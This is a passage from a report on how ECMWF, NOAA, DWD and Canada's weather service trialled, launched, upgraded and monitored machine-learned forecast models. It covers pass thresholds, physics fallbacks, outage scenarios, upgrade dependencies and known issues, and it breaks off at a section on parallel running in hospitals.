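DWD's six-month trial may have been as informative as ECMWF's 16-month trial, the longest. ECMWF gained early experience of how such forecasts behave, but DWD tested the model it went on to use and gave forecasters a structured role. However, DWD's trial missed Germany's thunderstorm season, and its re-forecasts could provide only scores for that season.

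ECMWF and NOAA have published who approves an upgrade to a physics model and what steps it goes through. The first learned models were a much larger change in method, but none of the three centers named the person or body that approved its model in its launch announcement or, in DWD's case, in the developers' account. The people who usually approve upgrades probably made the decision, but the public cannot see what they asked for or whether any of them objected.

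### Whether any center set a pass mark in advance

None of the four centers appears to have published, before its trial, the scores a learned model had to reach. Frolov and colleagues said that Project EAGLE would let researchers test models against NOAA's "trusted forecast metrics", a phrase that specifies no required scores. Göcke and colleagues refer to DWD's quality standards without stating them. ECMWF's written procedure for physics upgrades relies on the judgment of its directors and allows an upgrade that leaves the scores unchanged.

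Centers did announce dates in advance. ECMWF named summer 2025 for its ensemble, and NOAA proposed October 2026 for the new GFS while still collecting comments on whether to introduce it. A published date puts pressure on a center to finish, but the center can still delay. In 2017 ECMWF postponed a physics upgrade by about three months after late tests exposed problems.

Each of the three centers accepted a learned model that did worse than its physics model on at least one measure the center had checked, so none can have required the learned model to be at least as good on every measure. They seem to have asked whether the learned model added something useful while the physics model continued to cover the learned model's weak points. That is a sensible test for an additional forecast but too weak for a replacement.

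### The case for fixed thresholds

A pass mark set in advance makes a center less likely to mistake a chance result for an improvement. Suppose a learned model and a physics model are equally good, and the center compares them on 20 independent scores. At the usual 95% level, each score has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant win for the learned model by luck, so the chance of at least one such win is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. A center that chooses its headline score after seeing the results could report that win as an improvement.

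The same problem arises if the center doesn't set the length of the trial in advance. If it tests the accumulated scores five times at equal intervals and stops as soon as the difference is significant, the chance of finding a significant difference between two equally good models rises from 5% to about 14%. The center can avoid this by fixing the length or correcting for the repeated tests.

These risks are small for the results on upper-air wind and temperature, where learned models have outperformed physics models by wide margins at several centers. They are more serious for close results, such as the comparison between AICON and ICON, and for figures with no stated basis, such as NOAA's gain of 18 to 24 hours.

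Thresholds also help people outside the center. A fire service that uses DWD's forecasts cannot read a scorecard with thousands of cells, but it could understand a commitment that a new model will not miss severe gales more often than the old one. Within the center, thresholds make it easier for staff to refuse to launch a model after a minister's visit has been scheduled.

### The case for judgment

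The simplest threshold would be that the learned model's error must not exceed the physics model's, and this would reject some useful models. Let a and b be the RMSE of the physics model and the learned model, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. If neither model has a bias, the average of the two forecasts has the error

RMSE of the average = ½ √( a² + b² + 2ρab )

If a physics model has an error of 2.0 degrees, a learned model has an error of 2.2 degrees, and the correlation between their errors is 0.6, the average of the two forecasts has an error of 1.88 degrees, 6% lower than the physics model alone. With a correlation of 0.8, the average has an error of 1.99 degrees, almost no improvement. Whether to add a learned model therefore depends partly on how much its errors differ from the physics model's, which a threshold on the learned model's error alone does not account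 for.

Fixed thresholds can also lead developers to choose the wrong model. DWD's 13 km version of AICON, which became operational, had more mixed results against ICON than a 52 km test version that used multi-step training. An RMSE threshold would probably have favored the 52 km version, but AICON's developers rejected multi-step training because they wanted to preserve small-scale detail.

A good model can also fail a strict test by chance. Suppose a center requires one-sided 95% confidence that the new model is no more than 5% worse than the old one, and that the two are equally good but their scores on a single forecast typically differ by 20%. Six months with two forecasts a day gives about 360 cases, which are worth about 120 independent ones if consecutive results have a correlation of 0.5.

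| Length of test | Independent cases | Chance of passing on one variable | Chance of passing on five unrelated variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 120 | 86% | 48% |
| 12 months | 243 | 99% | 94% |

A center that applied this rule to five variables after six months would reject an equally good model about half the time. A year of cases mostly solves the problem, and a learned model can re-forecast a past year with little computation. The objection is therefore strong for rare events, where extra months add few cases, and weak for everyday temperature and wind.

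People can also judge faults that nobody expected. For example, no one would have set a limit on false rain at coastal grid points before seeing it. A person looking at the maps can notice such a fault and decide how much it matters, but only if they check the right region and lead time.

The two approaches can work together if the threshold applies to a particular use of the model. A center could state in advance that forecasters may rely on the learned model for gale warnings only if it forecasts gales at least 80% as often as they occur. Developers could not pass that test by smoothing the forecasts. A model that failed could still become operational for temperature and rain, with instructions to take strong winds from the physics model. NOAA came close to this when it announced that AIGFS was better on cyclone tracks and worse on intensity, but it did so after the trial and did not say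 how large a loss of skill it would have considered unacceptable.

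## Whether the physics model still works as a fallback

ECMWF, NOAA and DWD could accept learned models with known faults because they kept their physics models running. This is unusual because a center that upgrades a physics model normally switches off the old version, as NOAA did with several models at once in November 2026.

### Replacing old models and adding new ones

On 3 November 2026, NOAA introduced the Rapid Refresh Forecast System (RRFS), a physics model that covers North America on a 3 km grid, and REFS, an ensemble based on it. NOAA switched off several older regional physics systems the same day, including the North American Mesoscale model (NAM), the ensemble SREF, and HREF, the ensemble that forecasters had evaluated in 2020. It described the old systems as an aging patchwork.

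According to the National Weather Service's *Implementation of the Rapid Refresh Forecast System (RRFS)* (2026), the new models would start and the old ones stop on the same day, and the agency would postpone the change only for significant weather. Users therefore could not go back to the old models after the launch. They got a test feed of the new forecasts, planned to begin about 12 weeks before the launch. In 2025, the agency had also asked for comments on the retirement, and it hoped then to make the change in early 2026 (National Weather Service's *Soliciting Comments on Proposed Discontinuation of the North American Mesoscale (NAM) model* (2025)).

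The meteorologist Alan Gerard (2026) explains in *Incredible rainfall causes flash flooding that leaves 2 dead in Florida* why a weather service retires models that forecasters still find useful. Even a model that nobody is developing uses a lot of computing time, and staff have to keep its code working as observing systems and communications networks change. A new physics model needs those resources. A learned model takes so little computing time to run that a service can usually add one without retiring an older model.

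The retirement also ended products that depended on the old models. Pilots lost the text tables of winds and temperatures aloft, which the agency had produced from the NAM. The trade publication AIN's *NWS Retired Text-Based Winds and Temperatures Aloft Tables for U.S. Nov 3* (2026) reports that the agency now directs pilots to a graphical product.

Nadocast, a learned system that estimates the probability of severe weather, stopped too. Its developers had trained it on HREF forecasts, and it used new ones as input every day. Gerard had heard of tests with REFS as input but knew of no firm plan to bring Nadocast back. He argues that before retiring a physics model, the agency will now have to consider which AI systems rely on it.

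Gerard also regrets the loss of variety, because HREF combined several different physics models, while REFS consists mainly of variations on one. Still, he has found REFS an excellent tool so far. However, Turner says in *Update on NOAA's High-Resolution Rapid Refresh Forecast Models* that two other regional physics models, the HRRR and the RAP, will keep running.

### What it means to have a fallback

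A physics model can be a fallback in the simple sense that the center still runs it every day. ECMWF, NOAA and DWD all do, so a user who doubts the learned model can switch to the physics forecast at once.

The physics system also produces the analysis that the learned model starts from. This gives a center a strong reason to keep the physics system, but it means the learned model cannot fully take over if the physics system fails.

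To keep the fallback working, the center also needs people who can read, repair and improve the physics model. A programmer who suspects an error in it can look for the formula that caused it, whereas the millions of parameters in a neural network have no separate meanings to check. But a physics model left alone for five years would gradually get worse as old satellites failed and new ones went unused.

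Some of the code is especially expensive to maintain. ECMWF's assimilation method uses extra versions of the forecast model to calculate how a small change in the starting state would alter the forecast. Farchi, Chrust and colleagues (2026) say in *Batched NN 4D-Var* that few modern global models have such code and that it is costly to develop and maintain. ECMWF is still investing in its physics model. For example, its *Newsletter No. 186* includes an article on adapting the IFS to run on GPUs.

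Forecasters who stopped looking at the physics model every day would also know less about how to correct it when they needed it. Gerard says that meteorologists learn a model's biases and quirks over years of use, which is partly why they object when an old model is retired.

### Which forecasts continue when something fails

The centers do not appear to have published any drill or outage reports that cover both kinds of model, so the table below is inferred from how the systems are connected.

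| Failure | Physics forecast | Learned forecast | Who would probably notice first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The learned model's hardware stops | Continues | Missing | Operators, at once |
| The supercomputer stops | Missing | No new forecast after the last analysis | Operators, at once |
| The analysis is corrupted | Wrong | Wrong, probably in a similar way | Assimilation staff or another center, perhaps hours later |
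| The weather is unlike the training data | Better for extreme wind, less clearly so for heat | Often too weak, especially from a model trained on squared error | Forecasters who compare the two |

The physics model works best as a fallback when the learned model's hardware stops, provided that users have prepared for the switch. The two models differ in grid, file format and delivery time. AIFS Single forecasts normally arrive before those of the IFS, so an energy company that relies on AIFS Single would have to wait for the IFS.

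If a technician loaded the wrong set of parameters, the error would be harder to catch because the model might still produce smooth, plausible maps. DWD cannot detect this with an exact rerun because it has given up bit-for-bit reproducibility. But AICON and ICON start from the same analysis, so an unusually large difference between them in the first hours would be a warning sign.

If the supercomputer fails, a learned model can still run without it but usually adds little, because the supercomputer also produces the analysis that the learned model starts from. By the time of the failure, the learned model has usually already made its forecast from the last analysis, and running it again would give almost the same result.

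That last forecast would still be useful. In ECMWF's tests on 2023, AIFS forecasts were as accurate on some upper-air measures as IFS forecasts made 12 to 24 hours later. After an outage of that length, the latest AIFS forecast would therefore be roughly as accurate on those measures as a new IFS forecast would have been. In a longer outage, it would be less accurate.

Learned models could help more if the center lost only part of its computing power. It could use the rest to make the analysis and leave the forecast to the learned model. A center could also borrow an analysis from abroad. In WP-MIP, the American learned model did better on days 3 to 7 when started from ECMWF's analysis than from NOAA's own. NOAA could therefore probably run the AIGFS from ECMWF's analysis during an outage, if it had prepared the software beforehand. A physics model can also start from a borrowed analysis,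 but it would still need a supercomputer.

If both models start from the same analysis, a corrupted analysis makes both forecasts wrong. Suppose a fault makes the analysis 3 degrees too warm over part of the Atlantic. If the physics model adds an error of 0.5 degrees and the learned model an error of −0.5 degrees, the forecasts are 3.5 and 2.5 degrees too warm. They differ by only 1 degree, so a forecaster could easily conclude that both are accurate.

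The same applies to ensembles, because AIFS ENS starts from the physics ensemble's states, as *Multivariate phase-space interpretation of ensemble forecasts* (2026) describes. Its 50 members differ from one another, but a fault in the analysis would affect them all.

Sharing an analysis can greatly increase the chance of losing both forecasts. Suppose, with invented figures, that each forecast model fails in one run out of 500 and each analysis in one run out of 1,000, all independently. At four runs a day, two models with separate analyses would fail together about once in 76 years. With a shared analysis, they would fail together about one and a half times a year, almost always because of the analysis, so making the models more reliable would hardly help.

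The people who run the assimilation are the most likely to notice a problem, because they can see how far incoming observations differ from the short forecast. Comparing the analysis with another center's would also help. If they found a problem, the center would have to restart from an earlier sound analysis, because each new analysis builds on a forecast made from the last one.

The two models might fail in somewhat different ways. A learned model can respond badly to a starting state unlike those in its training data, even a realistic one, as ECMWF found when it tested outside models on the changed analysis from its 2026 physics upgrade. A sudden disagreement between the two could then reveal the problem, but centers can't count on that.

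When the weather is unlike the training data, it helps that both models start from the same analysis, because any large difference between their forecasts must come from the models. If the physics model forecasts a record gale and the learned model a moderate one, the forecaster has a reason to look more closely.

The physics model is not always the safer choice. It predicted record wind better than single learned forecasts did, but learned ensembles missed far fewer heat records than ECMWF's physics ensemble. Forecasters therefore need to work out before an event which model to prefer for each hazard, while they still have time to check the evidence.

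### Forecasts made directly from observations

ECMWF's AI-DOP forecasts directly from observations, so unlike ECMWF's other learned models, it does not depend on the analysis. Boucher, Alexe and colleagues say in their conference slides *AI-Direct Observation Prediction* (2026) that the operational AIFS "still has a hard dependency" on the assimilation system. They describe two parallel streams of forecasts, one based on the analysis, using physics or hybrid methods, and one learned purely from observations. ECMWF has not settled the design of the purely learned system, and AI-DOP is one candidate.

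A programming error that corrupted the analysis would not affect AI-DOP, but a faulty observation could reach both systems because both receive their data through the same ECMWF software for collecting and preparing observations. According to ECMWF, AI-DOP gets new data every ten minutes and could in principle update its forecast every half hour, which would make it useful during a supercomputer outage if it ran on separate machines.

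Boucher and colleagues say they are only starting to tackle several problems with AI-DOP, including the loss of an instrument, quality control and the addition of new satellites. A physics system that loses a satellite can still use its short forecast and its remaining observations.

*AI-DOP*, an ECMWF newsletter article by Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, compares GraphDOP, an earlier AI-DOP model, with IFS forecasts at the same resolution for June 2022, scoring both against observations.

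| Northern hemisphere outside the tropics, June 2022 | GraphDOP compared with the IFS |
|---|---|
| Temperature, wind and pressure patterns higher up | About equal for the first 24–36 hours, then worse |
| Temperature at two meters | Initial error of 1.8 degrees against 2.4, with the lead gone by day 4 |
| Wind at ten meters | Lower error out to day 10 |

These results suggest that an observation-based model could provide a usable forecast for a day or two in an emergency. But they cover only one summer month, and errors were higher in winter, which the developers attribute partly to a lack of observations of winter conditions such as snow. Some of GraphDOP's gain near the surface may come from its training to predict station readings, which lets it learn how a station differs from the area around it. The raw IFS forecast does not attempt this. The version now running in real time is a different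 model, adapted from the AIFS, so these scores are only a rough guide to its accuracy.

Machine-learned models trained on analyses and reanalyses also depend on the physics system for their training data. Meteorological Technology International's *Machine learning opens new possibilities for global atmospheric reanalysis* describes a prototype reanalysis for 1981 to 2022 made with a version of AIFS trained only on observations. If later versions prove accurate enough, developers could train new models without a physics-based reanalysis.

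### Learned models inside the physics system

Other researchers are putting learned models inside the physics system. An assimilation system combines a short forecast with observations. To do this, it has to estimate how uncertain the forecast is in each place and how its errors are related, for example how the wind should change if the temperature forecast was too low. Centers estimate both from an ensemble of short physics forecasts, which takes a lot of computing.

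Toedtli, Ahijevych and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble Covariance Propagation with Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*, tested whether GraphCast could run the 20 ensemble members that supply the uncertainty while a physics model, MPAS, made the central forecast. They ran the cycle at six-hour intervals over a month of real observations from 2018, including satellite data, and compared it with a cycle that used MPAS throughout.

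The version with GraphCast produced six-hour forecasts at least as close to NOAA's analysis as those of the physics-only version, except near the top of the model. There its forecasts became clearly worse after about two days, possibly because GraphCast's data don't extend as high as those of MPAS. A month of stable running is an advance, since an earlier experiment by another group failed when it used a learned model for all the forecasts and observed only surface pressure. But both models ran on coarse grids of about 100 km, and one month is a short test for a system that has to run for years.

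If a center adopted this method, the two systems would depend on each other. At present, a fault in the AIGFS cannot spoil a GFS forecast. If a learned model helped to make the analysis, its faults could reach the physics forecast too. A center could limit the risk by keeping a physics ensemble ready to take over, but that would reduce the savings.

Farchi and colleagues add a neural network inside the IFS that corrects the physics model after every time step. They train it on observations, through the same assimilation system that makes the analysis. When they trained it on periods in date order, some errors fell by more than 10% within those periods, but the gains did not carry over to new weather. Training on periods in random order, and averaging the adjustments from several periods at once, gave consistent improvements on new data. Training through the assimilation system requires the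 expensive extra versions of the physics model, which gives a center another reason to maintain them.

### Physics models steered by a learned model

A steered model, one of the hybrids in WP-MIP, leaves the physics code in place and adds one term to its equations. Polichtchouk, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging*, used this form in ECMWF's physics ensemble:

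rate of change of X = physics − f × g × (X_physics − X_learned) / τ

Here X is the large-scale part (patterns more than about 2,000 km across) of the temperature or of the air's rotation. The time scale τ is 12 hours. The factor f increases the pull gradually over the first half day, and g switches it off in the stratosphere, where learned models are not consistently better.

If the physics model is 2 degrees warmer than the learned one over a large region, the term at full strength cools it by about a sixth of a degree per hour at first. If nothing else acted on the temperature, the gap would shrink to about 0.7 degrees after 12 hours and 0.3 degrees after 24. Smaller features such as thunderstorms and the cores of cyclones still develop according to the physics equations.

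Polichtchouk and colleagues ran 50-member forecasts every day from October 2025 to May 2026, with and without steering. Steering extended skill by up to two days in the tropics and by about half a day elsewhere. It also improved tropical cyclone tracks without making the storms too weak. Near the surface, the gains were up to 15% against ECMWF's analysis but only 1–3% against station observations, so people on the ground would notice much less than a 15% improvement.

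*Hybrid weather prediction using spectral nudging toward machine-learning forecasts* (2026) reports similar gains for ECMWF's single forecast, along with fewer very poor forecasts. ECMWF has not made either version operational.

In late May 2026, Canada's weather service replaced its physics-only single global forecast with a hybrid steered by GEML, a learned model based on GraphCast. Environment and Climate Change Canada (2026) says it tested the hybrid beside the existing system for more than a year while meteorologists monitored the results. The agency considered GEML alone unsuitable for operations because it forecasts only a limited number of variables and smooths out fine detail. The Meteorological Service of Canada estimates that the hybrid adds about half a day of forecast skill at day 7.

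Canada's decision is more like the RRFS launch than those of the AIFS, AIGFS and AICON, because the new system replaced the old one. The physics model still runs every day and staff still have to maintain it, so in that sense the fallback is in good condition. Setting the steering term to zero would in principle restore an ordinary physics forecast. But users of the single global forecast no longer get an unsteered version to compare with the learned model.

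In NOAA's HGEFS ensemble, forecasters can see when the physics and learned members disagree because the spread widens. Steering the physics model toward the learned forecast reduces that disagreement. If the learned model has a large-scale pattern wrong, the physics model follows it within a day or so, and the forecast still looks realistic. A center that adopts steering could keep a useful comparison by continuing to run an unsteered physics forecast, perhaps on a coarser grid.

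The danger is smaller for the period that most warnings cover. Separovic, Husain and colleagues (2026) say in *Advancing Global Weather Prediction at ECCC Using Spectral-Nudging-Based Hybrid NWP-MLWP Modelling* that Canada's hybrids improve forecasts very little in the first 72 hours. They want to improve these early forecasts by extending the steering to smaller features, which would also give the learned model more influence over forecasts close to the event.

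### What the centers say they will keep

The National Weather Service told CBS News at the launch that NOAA does not intend to replace its physics models with learned ones. ECMWF said the AIFS would run "side by side" with the IFS, and *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* presents the AIFS launch as a commitment to both methods.

These statements cover present intentions, but not how long the physics forecasts will continue, how often they will run or on how fine a grid. Because ECMWF lets users choose the model, demand for the IFS could fall even if ECMWF never decides to retire it.

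### Whether cheap learned models will draw money away

Physics models use most of a center's forecast computing, and learned models now beat them on many average scores. A finance ministry could reasonably ask why it should pay for a new supercomputer when learned models need so little computing. Dropping the learned model would save almost nothing, so anyone seeking savings will consider cutting the physics model.

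Some people inside the weather services already want to spend less on conventional computing. In slides on Canada's forecasting computers, Fortier (2025) writes, "We can't continue throwing CPUs [ordinary processors] at this problem." Fortier also describes PARADIS, a Canadian learned model, as on track to replace the steering method by the end of 2026, so Canada's steered physics model may be temporary.

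The usual reply is that cutting the physics system would also damage the learned model, which needs the analysis as a starting state and for further training. This is a good reason to keep funding data assimilation.

Data assimilation gives centers less reason to keep paying for long physics forecasts than for short ones, because it needs forecasts only a few hours long. ECMWF runs its physics ensemble out to 15 days. A center could keep the analysis, leave everything after the first day to the learned model, and save a great deal of computing. It would then have no physics forecast to turn to for a storm five days away. If learned models take over part of the analysis, or if AI-DOP, which forecasts directly from observations, becomes good enough to make the analysis unnecessary, the case for funding the assimilation will weaken too.

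Steered models give a better reason to run the long forecasts. Steering improves the physics model's large-scale forecasts, in the tropics by as much as many years of development would, and keeps the model's detail and full set of variables. Money spent on a supercomputer therefore buys a better forecast than before. This argument holds only while the physics model adds something that learned models lack, such as accurate storm intensity, and developers of learned models are working on those weaknesses.

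The centers are still investing in physics models. NOAA launched the RRFS less than a year after its learned models and is preparing a new version of the GFS. But both projects began well before the learned models became operational, so they are weak evidence of what the centers will fund next. How a center justifies its next supercomputer will be better evidence.

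## Upgrades and monitoring after the handoff

Centers upgrade an operational learned model to correct its faults, as NOAA did in July 2026. They may also have to upgrade it when they change the physics system that supplies its starting states, as ECMWF had to in May 2026.

### ECMWF's joint upgrade of 12 May 2026

With the 06 UTC run on 12 May 2026, ECMWF upgraded its physics model from cycle 49r1 to cycle 50r1, AIFS Single from version 1.1 to version 2, and AIFS ENS from version 1 to version 2. ECMWF upgraded them together because AIFS ENS version 1 had performed worse in tests when it started from the new cycle's analyses.

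IFS Cycle 50r1 produces more accurate analyses than the old cycle. It has a new ocean and sea-ice model, represents snow on sea ice, and uses all two-meter temperature observations in the analysis, as Chevallier, Clare and Lang (2026) describe in their webinar slides, *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2*. Most of the physics model's surface forecasts improved by 1–4%. Without retraining, however, the first version of the AIFS had two-meter temperature errors up to 20% larger when it started from the new analyses, according to Clare and colleagues. In slides for its 2026 user meeting, ECMWF (2026) called this an "unexpected adverse reaction".

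### Why a better analysis made the forecasts worse

A learned model is fitted to the analyses it was trained on, including their systematic errors. Suppose the old analyses put winter air over Arctic sea ice at −27 degrees and the new ones correctly put it at −30 (these figures are invented). A network trained on the old analyses but started from −30 warms the air back toward −27 over the next few steps. The physics model keeps the air cold because it now includes the insulating snow on the ice.

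In this example the forecast is 3 degrees from the new analysis but no further from the truth than before, so part of the measured loss of accuracy can come from the change in the reference data. The rest is a real loss, because a network can respond unpredictably to combinations of ice, ocean and air temperature that were absent from its training data.

NOAA had a similar problem when it first used its own analyses to start GraphCast, which Google DeepMind had trained on ECMWF data. Tabas and colleagues call this "initial shock". Their fine-tuned model had larger errors than the GFS for many variables in the first two days of the forecast, which they attribute partly to too little NOAA training data.

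### How ECMWF adapted the AIFS

ECMWF fine-tuned the AIFS, continuing its training on a smaller, more relevant dataset. This dataset was about five months of analyses from early versions of cycle 50r1, covering mid-May to September 2024 and December 2024.

Chantry and colleagues tried two methods. The first added a training phase at the end that used only the new analyses. Depending on how large an adjustment they allowed at each step, the network either fitted those few months too closely or failed to learn the new conditions. The second method worked better. It mixed the new analyses with the older operational ones in the existing final phase.

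The final phase of training AIFS ENS took little computing, with only 7,900 steps compared with 300,000 on ERA5. New analyses were scarcer, because ECMWF has to run a new assimilation system over past months before it can train on the results. The five months of new analyses included only one month of northern winter, and Clare and colleagues think this explains the AIFS's remaining weakness in Arctic temperature.

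### What the scorecards compared

ECMWF compared version 2 of each AIFS model with its predecessor in two ways. The first comparison started each version from its own analysis to show the change users would see on 12 May. Version 2 of AIFS Single was mostly better for the first five days. The second started both versions from the new analysis to show the benefit of upgrading AIFS along with the physics model, rather than upgrading the physics model alone. Version 2 was better overall in that comparison.

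The second comparison better supports the joint upgrade, because ECMWF could not keep the old analysis once it had changed the physics system. The first is more relevant to users of the old forecasts who want to know whether the new ones are as good.

Before the launch, Clare and colleagues described the remaining effect on Arctic temperature as small. On launch day, Chantry and colleagues reported an increase of up to 30% in Arctic temperature errors, which is hard to call small, although it comes from scoring against the changed analysis. Against observations, they found that AIFS ENS still generally forecast Arctic temperature better than the upgraded physics model, so Arctic users had little reason to switch to the physics forecasts.

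The test period also fell entirely in the northern winter and early spring, so ECMWF would not see how version 2 handled a northern summer in live use until after the launch.

### What the link does to later upgrades

ECMWF can still update the AIFS without changing the physics model, as it did with version 1.1 in 2025. But it told users that a new cycle of the physics model will very probably require a new AIFS. A problem with the retrained AIFS could now delay a physics model upgrade that is otherwise ready.

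ECMWF has tentatively scheduled version 3 of the AIFS for the last quarter of 2026. That timing would let the model train on more analyses from cycle 50r1. ECMWF also wants to remove hard dependencies between its systems, and gives this as one reason for developing models that learn directly from observations.

Other systems that depend on ECMWF's physics model or its analyses are affected too:

- ECMWF stopped running the outside experimental models on 12 May, partly because the new analysis would have made two of them less accurate.
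- Anyone who had downloaded the first version of the AIFS and started it from ECMWF's analyses faced the same loss of skill and had to change versions too.
- ECMWF recalibrates ecPoint, a post-processing system, with every new cycle, according to ECMWF's *Blog from May, 2026* (2026). This matters most when a cycle changes the model's rainfall, as 50r1 did.
- NOAA's learned model did better from ECMWF's analyses in WP-MIP, but those analyses were from 2024. NOAA would need to repeat the test before relying on ECMWF's analyses as a backup.

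NOAA may face the same problem with its own analyses when it introduces version 17 of the GFS. Tabas and colleagues had already complained that the record of consistent NOAA analyses was short because it began only in March 2021, with version 16. If version 17 changes the analysis substantially, NOAA will again have only a short record of consistent analyses to train on.

### NOAA's upgrade of 27 July 2026

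AIGFS version 1.1 was meant to correct faults in the model itself. In its notice, the National Weather Service lists three changes to the training, which it says improve forecasts of tropical cyclone intensity and rain and reduce blurring at longer lead times.

The main change was to the loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Version 1.1 replaces squared error at each grid point with a loss based on spherical harmonics, which are wave patterns on a sphere. A simple case shows why this can help. Take one pattern with a true strength of 1, let b be its strength in the forecast, and let ρ be the correlation between the forecast pattern and the real one. Then:

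squared error = (b − 1)² + 2b(1 − ρ)

The first term penalizes the wrong strength and the second penalizes the wrong position. Weakening the pattern reduces the second term, so the total is lowest at b = ρ. If the model can place a pattern only with a correlation of 0.5, it has the lowest error when it forecasts the pattern at half strength.

*Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (2025) introduced a loss that separates the two penalties, so that a model gains nothing by weakening a pattern it cannot place. For this simple case it becomes:

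new loss = (b − 1)² + 2 × max(1, b²) × (1 − ρ)

| Forecast strength, with ρ = 0.5 | Squared error | New loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (blurred) | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 1 (full strength) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Fine-tuning GraphCast with this loss improved its effective resolution, roughly the smallest scale at which its forecasts keep realistic detail, from 1,250 km to 160 km. It also improved forecasts of cyclone strength and extreme surface winds. NOAA does not give its formula in the notice, but it applied the same kind of loss to a model descended from GraphCast, so similar gains are plausible.

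NOAA also changed the loss to use wind speed and direction instead of the west–east and south–north components. Suppose a cyclone is equally likely to pass on either side of an island, bringing a 20 m/s wind from the west or from the east. The components average to zero, which would mean calm air, but the average speed is still 20 m/s.

The other two changes were to the training data and schedule. NOAA fine-tuned version 1.1 on four years of its own analyses, whereas Tabas and colleagues had used about a year and a half. It trained the model on forecasts of up to 72 hours. Tabas and colleagues had gone straight to sequences of 78 to 84 hours, and suspected that this was one cause of the poor scores in the first two days.

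The notice contains no scores, so the size of the gains is unknown. The upgrade covers only the single forecast, not the AIGEFS or HGEFS ensembles. NOAA had reported weak cyclone intensity in HGEFS, the hybrid ensemble.

### Which version introduced the new loss

In its change log, NOAA credits version 1.0, launched in December 2025, with a spectral loss, revised pressure-level weights, and hurricane intensity forecasts comparable to those of the GFS, but the other documents contradict this.

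The log cites Tabas and colleagues for the training of version 1.0. In March 2025 they described a model trained with GraphCast's original squared-error loss, attributed the weak cyclones to that loss, and listed a new loss and new level weights as future work. NOAA may have made both changes before December, but Wang and colleagues in October and NOAA in its December launch release still reported weaker intensity forecasts.

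In its July notice, the National Weather Service describes version 1.1 as replacing the grid-point squared error loss, so the operational model must have used that loss until 27 July. The log entry is almost certainly a record of development work that reached users only with version 1.1. The Service does not mention the level weights in the notice, so it is less clear when NOAA revised them or whether it has done so in the operational model.

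The mistake matters to anyone who uses old forecasts. A researcher who trusted the log would assume the AIGFS hurricane intensity forecasts from the first half of 2026 were about as good as those of the GFS.

### Correcting the forecast instead of the model

ECMWF is testing a way to improve the AIFS's forecasts of cyclone intensity without retraining the model. *AIFS-TC* (2026) describes a small additional model that uses the winds, temperature and humidity around a storm to predict the error in the AIFS's intensity forecast, then corrects the forecast. The small model was trained on AIFS forecasts of cyclones from 2016 to 2024. An AI agent did much of the work, including downloading the cyclone records, designing 112 input features and running the evaluation.

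The corrected forecasts of tropical cyclone intensity are competitive with the best operational ones. ECMWF's *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* shows that they closely followed Hurricane Fausto's strengthening in July 2026, while the uncorrected forecasts kept it too weak.

This kind of correction is quick to build and doesn't change the rest of the forecast. But it is fitted to the errors of particular AIFS versions, so ECMWF will probably have to refit it when a new version makes different errors.

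### Continuing verification

NOAA opened public verification pages in June 2026, six months after the launch. The pages plot scores measured against both observations and analyses, according to the National Weather Service's *Addition of AIGFS/AIGEFS/HGEFS model verification* (2026). Users had less than six weeks to follow AIGFS version 1.0 there before NOAA replaced it.

Shi, Bentley and colleagues (2026) present early results for version 1.0 in a poster, *Development of Operational Verification Capability*. Version 1.0 had a significantly better anomaly correlation than the GFS for the height of pressure surfaces, and a smaller bias in two-meter temperature over the contiguous United States. Shi and colleagues plan to develop new measures for learned models.

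Those measures may be needed soon. NOAA reduced the blurring in version 1.1, which could make it look worse than version 1.0 on RMSE, just as the full-strength forecast in the worked example above has a larger squared error than the blurred one.

Monitoring takes longer to detect a small decline in accuracy than a large one. Suppose a center scores two forecasts a day against the physics model, the relative scores vary by 20% from one forecast to the next, and consecutive scores have a correlation of 0.5. A 20% rise in the learned model's errors would typically become statistically significant after about six days, and a 5% rise after about three months. Forecasters would probably notice a sudden failure before it became statistically significant, but a slow drift could go undetected for a whole season.

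### Lists of known issues

Forecasters cannot learn from scores what to look for on a map, so ECMWF publishes a list of known issues for each model. It updated the lists alongside the May upgrade. Problems that are no longer current stay on the lists in gray because they still affect archived forecasts.

ECMWF's *Known AIFS Single forecasting issues* describes false rain that appeared repeatedly at the same grid points, including one in the Fens in England and another in southern Mongolia. It was often only 1 or 2 mm a day but could reach 25 mm, sometimes under a clear sky. ECMWF traced it to an unphysical link with soil moisture, cut the weight of soil moisture in training by a factor of 100, and retrained the model. The false rain disappeared in version 1.1, which had skill equivalent to the previous version's.

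Other entries are useful warnings for particular users. AIFS Single can forecast rain without cloud, as well as tiny amounts of rain over the Sahara. Its solar radiation errors are unusually large around the Horn of Africa.

ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* lists unrealistic temperature and pressure patterns beneath high mountains, mostly after day 10. The ensemble's spread also exceeds its error for a range of variables, the opposite of the over-confidence Kocsis and Baran found for wind at stations. AIFS ENS starts from perturbations of the same size as the physics ensemble's, and ECMWF is looking into rescaling them.

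### Returning to an earlier version

None of the centers appears to have published the conditions under which it would withdraw a learned model or return to an earlier version. So far they have repaired faults in the next release. ECMWF released a retrained version in the summer of 2025, a few months after launch, to address the false rain, and NOAA took about seven months to address errors in cyclone intensity.

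Waiting was defensible in both cases because the faults were limited and users had the physics forecasts. It would be a poor response to a fault that made forecasts dangerous across a whole region. A center could prepare for such a fault by setting a rule for withdrawing the learned forecast, such as when its errors exceed the physics model's by a set margin for two weeks.

Upgrading the machine-learned and physics models together makes it harder to return to an earlier version. If ECMWF found a serious fault in AIFS version 2, it could reload version 1.1, but that version would have to start from the new analyses, which make its forecasts worse. Restoring the old analyses would mean reversing the physics upgrade, including its merged data streams and renamed files. ECMWF's quickest safe option would probably be to withdraw the AIFS and direct users to the physics model.

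DWD is better placed for now because it runs AICON in a container and could in principle reload an earlier version, provided the ICON analysis had not changed much in the meantime.

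## Parallel running in other critical systems

Weather forecasting is unusually well suited to parallel running. A center can score a ten-day forecast less than two weeks after making it, and the forecast does not change the weather. Both models forecast every case, and a learned model takes so little computing that a center can run it beside the physics model for a year. People who test AI for hospitals, cars and power grids also run new systems beside existing practice, but they often lack some of these conditions.

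### Silent trials in hospitals

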